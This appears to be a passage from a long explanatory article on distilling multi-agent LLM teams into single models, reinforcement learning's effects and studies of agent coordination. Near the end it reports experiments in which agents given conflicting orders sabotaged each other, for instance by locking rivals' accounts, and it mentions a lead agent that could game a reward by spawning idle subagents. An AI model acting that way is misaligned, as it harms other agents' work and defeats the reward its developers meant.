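The share is also meaningful only when the team outperforms the untrained model. If *T* is below *S*, there is no gap to close, and the formula can give a negative number even for a student that improved a lot.

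### Five debaters distilled into one model

Luo and colleagues ran 120 experiments with different teachers, students, training questions and methods. On average, distillation improved a single agent by 4.8%, which left it slightly below the debating team. Gains on the kind of task the student had trained on averaged 4% to 6%, with a maximum of 30%. Gains on other kinds averaged 1% to 3%, with a maximum of 7%.

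Student models improved by very different amounts. In their best runs, Gemma 7B, an older model, rose from 51.1% to 75.3% on GSM8K, while Qwen3-8B rose only from 88.2% to 89.6%.

In most of the experiments, a team of larger models, usually five copies of Qwen3-32B, taught a smaller one, so the student may have benefited as much from the size of those models as from their debate. The preview argument is about a team and a student of roughly equal ability. In the closest test of it, Qwen3-8B learned from debates among copies of itself. With step-by-step rewards, its GSM8K score rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, or about four questions on a test of some 1,300. Training directly on transcripts lowered the score in all eight runs. Perhaps there was little to learn, since a debate can't add much when the model already solves nearly nine problems in ten. Still, this result supports the second premise much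 less than the 4.8% average does.

Luo and colleagues also compared their method with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own solutions. Self-distillation gained 0.99% on GSM8K, compared with 1.62% for team distillation with step-by-step rewards, so about 60% of the gain did not require a team.

Their results on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, are even less favourable to the team. Here, training on correct answers alone helped every student. The table compares this with distilling debates among copies of Qwen3-32B using step-by-step rewards, the best of the three team methods for all five students. Both kinds of training used MedMCQA questions.

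| Student | Untrained | Trained on correct answers, no team | Distilled from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.7% | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 49.3% | 57.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3% | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.2% | 38.9% | 34.4% |

The team's reasoning added at most 0.3 points over plain answers, and three of the students scored 4 to 6 points lower with it. Medical exams mostly test knowledge, and debate is a poor way to teach facts. On GSM8K, where plain answers lowered scores, all five students improved with the team's reasoning and step-by-step rewards, though four gained less than 2 points.

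There is better evidence that students pick up a team's habits. An automatic judge's rating of how well a student checked its intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07 after training with step-by-step rewards. A single model would need this sort of behaviour to replace a separate checker, but it didn't produce many more right answers on these tests.

A student's size limits how much it can learn. When Luo and colleagues enlarged the debating team from five agents to ten and then twenty, the 0.6B student gained nothing and sometimes got worse, while Qwen3-8B kept improving, but by less each time. They suggest that the small student could not absorb the longer and more varied reasoning of a large team. They also conclude that a bigger process reward model helps even a small student, but the evidence is weak, because replacing a 0.6B reward model with an 8B one changed the average scores by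 at most 0.14 points.

### Distilling teams that use tools

AgentArk covers only reasoning, and its debaters never searched the web or ran a program. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already tried distilling teams that use such tools. They turned the runs of existing teams into transcripts in which one model plays all the roles and calls all the tools. They trained a student model on these transcripts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

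A transcript of the heat-pump report might contain the lead agent's plan, then the searches and notes on subsidies in Germany, France and Japan, one country at a time, and finally the comparison. Since all of this happens in one context, the student is a single model even though it plays every agent's role. It also has to cope with everything the subagents would have kept in separate contexts.

Li and colleagues reported the best results at the time on several web and coding benchmarks. But these results don't show how much of a team's lead the student acquired, and the reinforcement learning could have raised the scores without help from the team's transcripts. The project's web page, OPPO's *Chain-of-Agents* (2025), offers 7B and 32B models from before and after reinforcement learning, so other researchers can measure the two stages separately.

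Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, argues that a single agent can reproduce a team exactly only if the agents' messages fit into one sequence, all the agents depend on the same shared history, and all run on the same model. Debates and sets of independent attempts don't meet these conditions, so turning them into a single transcript loses something. A student distilled from a five-agent debate may match the team's score, but one run of the student doesn't contain five independent first answers.

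When a team does meet the conditions, training may be unnecessary. Li rewrote three small teams as instructions for one agent, using GPT-4o mini throughout. The single agent's accuracy was between 2 points lower and 4 points higher than the team's, so the teams had almost no advantage for distillation to transfer. The single agent also used 54% fewer tokens on average.

### Writing the team's methods down

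A developer can also keep what a team has learned outside the model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation to include knowledge that ends up in the weights, in reusable objects such as written skills and tools, or in the harness that runs the agent.

In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested written skills by turning each of four published data-analysis systems into a package of tools, background knowledge and instructions for one agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the systems were teams and others were closer to fixed pipelines. The agent's weights stayed the same, so this isn't absorption in the full sense, but it shows which parts of a team's method are worth copying.

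The tools and knowledge were fairly safe to pass on. The team's procedure, meaning its prescribed order of steps and its rules for choosing between them, could help or hurt on the very same problems. One set of problems asked the agent to estimate from data how much one thing affects another. Adding the team's procedure raised the agent's score by 19.6 points when Xu and colleagues scored it on choosing the right statistical method. When they scored it on the error in the final number, the procedure lowered the score by 10.3 points. (Both figures are on a normalised scale.)

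Their explanation begins with running the agent several times on one problem without the procedure. For each pair of runs, they measure how much the approaches differ and how much the scores differ. They then calculate

*F* = 1 − *ρ*,

where *ρ* is the rank correlation between those two differences. If *F* is near 0, runs that take different approaches get different scores, so it pays to steer the agent towards an approach that works. If *F* is near 1, the approach has little to do with the score, and a fixed procedure mainly prevents the agent from trying alternatives. *F* was 0.10 when the score depended on the choice of method and 1.03 when it depended on the numerical error. Across 16 such comparisons, the benefit of the procedure fell as *F* rose, with a correlation of −0.80.

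Training on whole transcripts also teaches the student model the team's procedure, so ordinary distillation may have the same problem. The student could learn to write out a planner's and a critic's steps even on tasks where the planning doesn't matter.

In the same experiments, the share of the gap closed varied across datasets. On one set of questions that the agent had to translate into database queries, the plain agent scored 59.2%, the original system 69.4% and the agent with the skill 67.4%, so the skill closed 80% of the gap. But on five of the 11 datasets, the plain agent beat the original system on every measure before it received any skill, which suggests that a published team can quite quickly stop being useful for distillation. In one of these tasks, reconstructing a network of causes in cell biology, the plain agent scored 86.9% and the original system 55.7%. Xu and colleagues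 left the original systems in their native form, so part of these differences may reflect older designs.

### Students that outscored their teachers

*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the full cycle of amplification and distillation. Three small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer questions jointly. Each model trains on the joint answers, and the improved models then collaborate again, for up to three rounds. Across 15 tasks, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the systems built from them by 14.9%. The number of problems that the group could solve but no single member could also grew. Distillation likewise improved both the single model and the larger system in AlphaGo Zero.

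The averages include methods other than agent teams. Of the four main ways of combining the models, only debate has agents exchange results. The others choose one model for each question, average the models' next-token predictions, or merge their weights into one model.

The debate results have a serious confound. On at least nine of the 15 tasks, three specialised models debating each other began with a lower score than they averaged alone. On TableMWP, a set of mathematics problems about tables, the debaters started at 42.5%, while the single models averaged 61.9%. Single models trained on the debaters' answers then reached 72.5%, while the debating team improved over the rounds to only 69.6%. The team never had a lead over the single models, so the trained models can't have improved by absorbing one.

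The table compares several of these results and includes two other collaboration methods that Feng and colleagues tried. LLM Blender ranks the models' answers and combines the best ones, and multiagent fine-tuning trains the models to debate. The single-model scores are averages over the group's members.

| Task and type of team | Single model before | Team before | Single model after | Share of the gap closed |
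|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, debate | 38.53 | 45.90 | 42.20 | 50% |
| MATH, debate | 77.41 | 81.28 | 81.97 | 118% |
| TheoremQA, debate | 27.92 | 30.25 | 33.58 | 243% |
| TableMWP, debate | 61.87 | 42.50 | 72.53 | no gap |
| TableMWP, LLM Blender | 58.93 | 78.40 | 61.87 | 15% |
| TableMWP, multiagent fine-tuning | 58.93 | 76.00 | 60.80 | 11% |

In these six comparisons, students didn't gain more where the team's lead was larger, as they should if they were absorbing the team's advantage. The largest gain, nearly 11 points, came from the team that scored far below its own members. Students of the two teams with leads of 17 and 19 points gained only 2 or 3 points. The very high shares come from small gaps, which a modest gain from any source can more than close.

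Fine-tuning itself probably explains much of the improvement. The models had to answer within 512 tokens, and training may have taught them to be brief and to put the answer in the expected form. Feng and colleagues also found that training on equal parts of the team's outputs, the strongest single model's outputs and the student's own outputs worked 4.67% better on average than training on the team's outputs alone. This suggests that the team wasn't the main source of the gains.

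Comparing a team with its average member is also misleading when the members differ a lot in ability. In another group, of three general-purpose models, the debate scored 74.6% on MATH, above the members' average of 73.0% but below the best member's 81.7%. A developer who wanted one good model would have done better to pick that member than to distil the debate.

### From small models to frontier training

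Developers of the largest models don't usually publish what they train on, so the evidence that distillation works at the frontier comes partly from small experiments like these. Some of the limits seen in these experiments should ease with scale. Larger students gained more from larger teams. Luo and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B got better at summarising meetings after training only on school mathematics. Its score on one measure of overlap with a reference summary rose from 14.9 to 17.8. The 0.6B student was too small to generalise in this way. A frontier model has far more capacity than either, and might learn more of a team's behaviour and apply it more widely.

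Small experiments can also use larger teachers, an advantage the best available model doesn't have. A 1.7B student can learn from a team of 32B models, but the best model can only learn from teams of models at its own level, as Qwen3-8B did when it gained its four questions.

The tasks also differ greatly from those that make teams interesting to a forecaster. Most of the distilled teams answered short questions with known answers, where a team has little or no lead over a single agent given the same compute. An experiment can't show whether training moves a team's structural advantage into one model if the team had no such advantage. The teams that write compilers or formalise proofs work for days and produce far more text than one context can hold, so a developer can't train a student to reproduce all of it in one pass. The developer would have to shorten the work, cut it into pieces, or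 teach the student to keep notes and discard what it has read.

Good examples of such work are expensive, too. Carlini's team of 16 agents spent just under $20,000 on one compiler. At that price, a thousand projects would cost about $20 million, which a large developer could afford, but 342,000 projects, to match the number of questions in AgentArk's training set, would cost nearly $7 billion. A developer could instead train a model on the many smaller jobs within each project, since tests can show whether most of them worked. This would make the model better at what each of the 16 agents did, but would not necessarily teach it to finish the compiler alone.

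## What reinforcement learning does to the need for a team

Reinforcement learning does not require a team's transcripts, because the model learns from its own graded attempts. But rewarding right answers does not determine how the model reaches them. If the model works alone during training, it may learn to propose, object, check and start again in its own reasoning, much as debating agents do with each other. If it can start subagents during training, it may learn to lead a team well. The preview argument holds only if the model learns to work alone, because a model that leads teams better gives people more reason to use them.

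### How reward can produce an internal debate

Suppose a model attempts many mathematics problems, and 20% of its attempts include a check such as "wait, that can't be right". Attempts with a check are right half the time, and the rest are right 30% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 10 are right with a check and 24 are right without one, so 29% of the right attempts include a check. If the developer trains the model to reproduce only its right attempts, about 29% of the next batch will include a check, and after two more rounds 54% will. Checks become more common even though the developer grades only the answers. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they spread habits in the same way. They also spread useless habits that happen to accompany right answers, so a habit can become common during training without having helped.

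In their work on "societies of thought", Kim and colleagues looked for such habits in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to each model and to an ordinary chat model built on the same base. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each chain of reasoning and counted four behaviours: asking a question and answering it, switching to another approach, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than the chat model's to contain a question and answer, 21 points more likely to contain a switch of approach, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. Chat models of every size rarely did these things, so size doesn't explain the difference.

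The word "society" may be too strong. Kim and colleagues count any move to a different idea, assumption or approach as a shift of perspective, so abandoning one calculation and trying another qualifies. They also had the judge divide the reasoning into separate voices, and tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. So the judge can tell real speakers apart, but when asked to find voices, it may also find them in reasoning that contains only ordinary checking and backtracking.

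Kim and colleagues tested whether these habits cause right answers by changing the internal activity of a small 8B model distilled from R1 while it solved number puzzles called Countdown. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They changed a pattern of activity that appears with words like "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening it made all four behaviours more common and raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on 1,024 puzzles. Weakening it made the behaviours rarer, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. More of this behaviour clearly helped, though the unmodified model's accuracy seems to have depended little on it.

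Their training experiment is closer to the preview argument. They took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model (one that has learned to continue text but has had no further training), and rewarded it on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for the right answer and 10% for the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model began to question and contradict itself more often. It also switched approaches more often until about step 160, then less often as it reached answers with fewer switches.

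In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the model on dialogues in which several simulated people solve a problem together, and another on single-voice solutions to the same problems, before starting reinforcement learning. At step 40 of reinforcement learning, the copy trained on dialogues scored about 38% and the other 28%. With a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores at step 150 were 40% and 18%. But a Qwen model that went straight to reinforcement learning eventually caught up with the copy trained on dialogues, so for Qwen, the dialogues seem mainly to have made learning faster.

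None of these experiments included an actual team, so they can't show how much of a team's lead the single model closed. The internal debate also probably replaces the part of a team that is easiest to replace. At matched compute, agents that debate do little better than a simple vote, and an internal debate doesn't provide a separate checker with fresh context.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

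A model that fails on its first try may still succeed on its fiftieth. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only helps it succeed in fewer tries on problems it could already solve. It compares models before and after training by pass@*k*, the average share of problems solved at least once in *k* tries. The models had up to 32 billion weights, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about images.

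With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than models without it, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the models without this training overtook those with it. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, a 32B model without the training solved about 9% more of the problems than the same model with it.

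A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 5% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |

Training made the model much better at A but moved it away from the unusual approach that sometimes worked on B. Training can therefore raise a model's average success rate across problems while reducing the number it can solve in many tries, even though a higher success rate on any one problem always makes repeated attempts at that problem more successful.

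Yue and colleagues checked whether the models had reached correct mathematics answers through faulty reasoning by reading the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each had solved. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern as the mathematics results. The researchers also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the untrained models were already fairly likely to write. With distillation, by contrast, student models could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher and solve problems that had been out of reach.

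*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) takes a similar view, crediting the training with helping models find knowledge already stored in their weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, usually with easier tasks before harder ones.

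The order of training tasks could matter a great deal. If a model gets each step of a three-step task right 1% of the time, it completes the whole task once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success for training to reward. If the developer first trains the model on tasks that use one step each, until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the three-step task 73% of the time.

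An above-zero chance of success is not enough to show that the untrained model already had the ability, because a model has some chance of writing almost any text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their untrained models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is a reasonable answer for competition mathematics. It is weaker for tasks that take hundreds of steps, where even the largest practical number of attempts might not produce one success. People most often use teams for these longer tasks.

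AlphaGo Zero is the clearest precedent for reinforcement learning that adds abilities. It began by playing random games, and no realistic number of those would have included one at the level it later reached. However, it learned from search and exact feedback.

As of late 2026, the question is still open for the largest models. The 2025 experiments used fairly small models, and most of the training was on short problems with checkable answers. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or training in which a model acts repeatedly in an environment, might get past the limit they found. Developers now train agents that way. But repeating the test requires the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies with closed models seldom release that version.

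### When many attempts preview the next model

If reinforcement learning only makes a model succeed in fewer attempts, its effect is fairly simple to forecast. An evaluator could run today's model 256 times on every task and list the tasks it solved at least once. Further reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve some of these on its first try, but it would add almost nothing to the list. A team of *k* independent agents with a perfect checker scores exactly pass@*k*, so its current score would show what a single attempt could achieve after more training.

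It would be a preview of the most that training could achieve, and real training falls well short of it. Yue and colleagues measured the shortfall as

Δ = pass@256 (before training) − pass@1 (after training).

In the made-up example, Δ is about 55 points, because 256 attempts solved nearly every problem and the trained model's single attempts averaged 45%. In the real experiments, Δ was large for all six training algorithms tested. Predicting that the next model would match today's pass@256 would therefore have been much too optimistic.

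The forecast also assumes that the next model starts from the same base. A new base model, or distillation from a stronger model, can let it solve tasks that were never on the list. So can more training on the same base, if reinforcement learning adds abilities, as some people think. And pass@*k* doesn't measure what teams can do when their agents build on each other's work. Sixteen agents can write a compiler together even if no single attempt by one agent would have produced it.

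### Training a model to lead a team

In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that trained coordination would replace hand-written roles. It compared these roles to "let's think step by step", which people added to GPT-4 prompts until training made it unnecessary. Epoch AI said it wouldn't be surprised by major announcements of training in coordination within a year or two. It was less sure about the long run, when a new kind of model might do parallel work internally.

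Epoch AI linked its prediction to Noam Brown's view that research on training several agents together should absorb the "bitter lesson". This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. That argument fits Brown's description of harnesses as a crutch. It gives developers a reason to replace their hand-written rules for the team with better ones found through training, but not a reason to drop the team.

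The first such announcement came about five months later, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with a feature called Agent Swarm. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a programmer who had written a hundred lines of if-else rules before she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand, and wondered why the model couldn't organise the work itself. K2.5's lead agent has no predefined roles or workflow and can create up to 100 subagents.

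The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training in which only the lead agent learns. The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model whose weights stay fixed, and the lead agent treats their reports like results from any other tool. This avoids having to work out from the final result which agents deserve a reward. A team can get the right answer even though one subagent did poor work, or fail even though most of them did well.

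Moonshot AI's reward has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ · *r*_parallel + *λ*₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf.

The last term, *r*_perf, measures how well the team did the task. The *r*_parallel term rewards the lead agent for starting subagents. Without it, training tended towards what the developers call serial collapse, in which the lead agent goes back to doing everything itself. But the lead agent could earn this reward by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so *r*_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only *r*_perf by the end.

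Serial collapse counts against the expectation that training produces teams by default. When rewarded only for results, this model drifted towards working alone. The developers think it got stuck because a lead agent that delegates badly at first gets less reward for delegating, and stops before it learns to do it well. Another possible explanation is that one agent was good enough for many of the training tasks. In either case, the model learned to lead a team because its developers rewarded it for trying to delegate.

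They also limited how long a team could take, counted in critical steps. For each stage of the work, the count adds the lead agent's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (*S*_main,ₜ + maxᵢ *S*_sub,ᵢ,ₜ).

Suppose the lead agent for the heat-pump report uses one step to start its subagents and one to write the report. The subagents take 20 steps for Germany, 25 for France and 15 for Japan. The total is 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 critical steps, compared with about 60 for a single agent doing the same searches in sequence. Splitting the German work in two would leave the total at 27, because France would still take 25 steps. The measure rewards a lead agent for dividing work evenly and finishing quickly. But it counts only the slowest subagent at each stage, so two systems with the same number of critical steps can use different amounts of compute.

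The following scores are from BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts on the web. The K2.6 scores come from Kimi's April 2026 announcement of that model.

| Setup | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, keeping its full history | 60.6% | — |
| Single agent, discarding its history when the context fills | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| Agent Swarm | 78.4% | 86.3% |

*Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm raised the score by 17.8 points, from 60.6% to 78.4%. A single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up gained 14.3 points, about 80% as much, so most of the swarm's advantage on this test seems to have come from avoiding a full context. The swarm's remaining lead was 3.5 points. It had a larger lead, 16.7 points, on Moonshot AI's own benchmark, which includes reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words. Moonshot AI built that benchmark to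 test swarms, so it probably shows them at their best. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent. These comparisons don't show how well the swarm would have done with a lead agent that had no special training.

Between K2.5 and K2.6, the single agent and the swarm each improved by about 8 points. The new single agent scored higher than the old swarm, as the preview argument predicts, but the new swarm still scored about 3 points higher than the new single agent. Moonshot AI also raised the subagent limit from 100 to 300. So a series of models can get better at both working alone and directing subagents, which fits the moving-frontier version of the claim better than full absorption.

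Other developers' practice is also mixed. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises developers on when to use fewer subagents and how to move the subagents' work into the main agent's loop. But the agent team behind the Fermat proof grew while its specialized scaffolding shrank. Martin and colleagues also used a newer model, which may be why general tools and a shared database were enough.

A model that starts many subagents doesn't necessarily organise them well. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as lead agents, measured how many subagents each model kept running at once and how much time this saved compared with doing the work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents save little time if they repeat each other's work or wait for one another.

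### Coordination as a separate skill

A model that does a task well alone can do it badly with a copy of itself. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each model solved mazes alone, with either one complete map or two half-hidden maps that together showed everything. Then two copies of the model received one half-hidden map each and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs. Together, the two copies had the same information as the single model with two maps, so the loss came from having to communicate.

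Some of the failures were simple. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. The start and the goal had the same coordinates either way, which hid the mismatch. OpenAI's o3 avoided this by first describing its map and numbering precisely. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, two copies of o3 scored 0.88 together. Two copies of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39, although that model could also solve mazes alone. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 then copied its partner's vaguer style.

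Davidson and colleagues found especially large drops in distilled models such as GPT-5 nano. If distillation weakens coordination, distilling a team into a single model could produce one that works well alone but coordinates worse in a later team. But distilled models are usually small, and their size may explain the drop. One small model, Grok-3 mini, coordinated very well, though, scoring 0.90, and its developer reportedly built it at that size without distillation.

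The experiment measures only the drawbacks of teamwork, since one agent could easily have held both maps. It also used models from 2025. *CooperBench* (2026) uses more realistic work, in which two coding agents add different features that require changes to the same code. According to its subtitle, coding agents "Cannot be Your Teammates Yet".

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 used newer models and larger groups. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and found 266. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and couldn't search as widely. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. This was an easy task for a team because one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work.

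In another experiment, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned many of the changes. With 80 agents, each of these models proposed around 900 changes and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still completed a large share of their changes. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

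Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence, but its own results are more mixed. In a third experiment, three agents received conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, and they often sabotaged each other, for instance by locking rivals' accounts. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater capability seems to help, but not reliably, since the most capable models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

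Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had some facts of its own that favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance, because the agents based their choice on the facts they all knew. A single agent given all the facts did better than the groups and was right nearly every time, so the groups' scores mostly measured how well their members shared what they knew.

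## Whether stronger models gain less from teams

If training teaches single models to do what a team does, the same team setup should help each new generation of models less. Several studies have found this pattern. But a team's gain can shrink even if no model has learned to do what the team did, and some of the strongest models still gain a lot from teams.

### A threshold at 45%

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied debate inside reasoning models.) *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The researchers tested eight or nine models on each of six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in total. In an independent team,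 three agents work separately and software joins their answers. In a centralized team, a lead agent directs three subagents. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its subagents can also message each other. Every setup had the same tools, instructions and total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Relative change, worst to best design |
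|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

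Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. PlanCraft is a poor fit for a team because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. The centralized team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

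The best-known finding is that extra agents bring little or nothing, or do harm, once a single agent scores above about 45% on the same tasks. It comes from a regression, an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. The relevant part is

score = … + 0.040*A* + 0.250*P* − 0.236*PA* + …,

where *P* is the single agent's score and *A* increases with the number of agents. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. Raising *A* by one changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236*P*, so more agents help when the single agent does badly and hurt when it does well. The change is zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%.

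That threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.66 above it. The average was about 46%, so the threshold is near the middle of the sample, where it would fall if teams made no difference on average. Across the whole study, teams changed scores by only −0.3%. Harder or easier benchmarks might have produced a different threshold.

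The evidence also weakened as the study grew. The first preprint covered 180 combinations on four benchmarks and gave the *PA* term a coefficient of −0.408, which shrank to −0.236 when two benchmarks were added. The cross-validated *R*² (the share of the variation in scores that the equation predicts for combinations left out of the fitting) fell from 0.513 to 0.373. A much simpler equation using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the threshold hardly improves the predictions.

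The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. The *PA* term is no longer significant after a correction for this (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the 0.250 coefficient on *P* survives the correction (p = 0.004). But that coefficient only means that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent also scores well. Another term that survives (p = 0.030) is better evidence for saturation. It suggests that designs that spread errors do relatively worse where the single agent is already good.

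*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Part of that success is built into the test, because the single agent's score determines both what the rule predicts and what the team has to beat. Each score came from 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 points. Suppose a single agent and a team would both average 45% over many tasks. If the single agent gets lucky and scores 55%, the rule predicts that the team won't help, and a team scoring 45% looks worse. If the single agent gets unlucky and scores 35%, the rule predicts that the team will help, and the same team looks better.

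The three sizes of GPT-5 show how mixed the results are. The team scores here are averages over the four designs.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, alone | SWE-bench Verified, team | Terminal-Bench, alone | Terminal-Bench, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 31% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 44% | 30% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% | 30% | 46% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the weakest model gained the most from working in a team, and the strongest scored lower in a team than alone. On Terminal-Bench, only the strongest model gained. Neither pattern is firm, because each score comes from 20 tasks, but a forecaster who saw only one of the benchmarks would probably draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

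The threshold applies to a model's performance on particular tasks, not its general strength, so even a very strong model scores below 45% on sufficiently hard tasks, where a team may help it. Kim and colleagues tested their equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. The equation predicted that a single agent would score 52.1%, ahead of the centralized team at 48.0% and the decentralized team at 49.6%. The single agents actually scored 45%, 36% and 34%, and both kinds of team beat them with all three models, by 3 to 14 points. Xin Liu, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that for tasks that divide naturally, coordination "continues to provide substantial value regardless of model capability".

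### Old team designs with newer models

In an earlier study, *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran team designs originally tested with ChatGPT on Gemini 2.0 Flash instead. The last column shows the net share of the single agent's errors that the team removed.

| Team design and benchmark | ChatGPT, alone → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone → team | Share of errors removed, ChatGPT → Gemini |
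|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63% → 31% |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP (programming) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33% → 6% |
| Debate, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35% → 13% |

The newer model left less room for improvement, but the teams also removed a smaller share of its remaining errors. The lack of room therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the smaller gains, unless the last few errors were unusually hard to fix. The ChatGPT scores come from the designs' original papers, so differences in how each group ran its tests may also have contributed.

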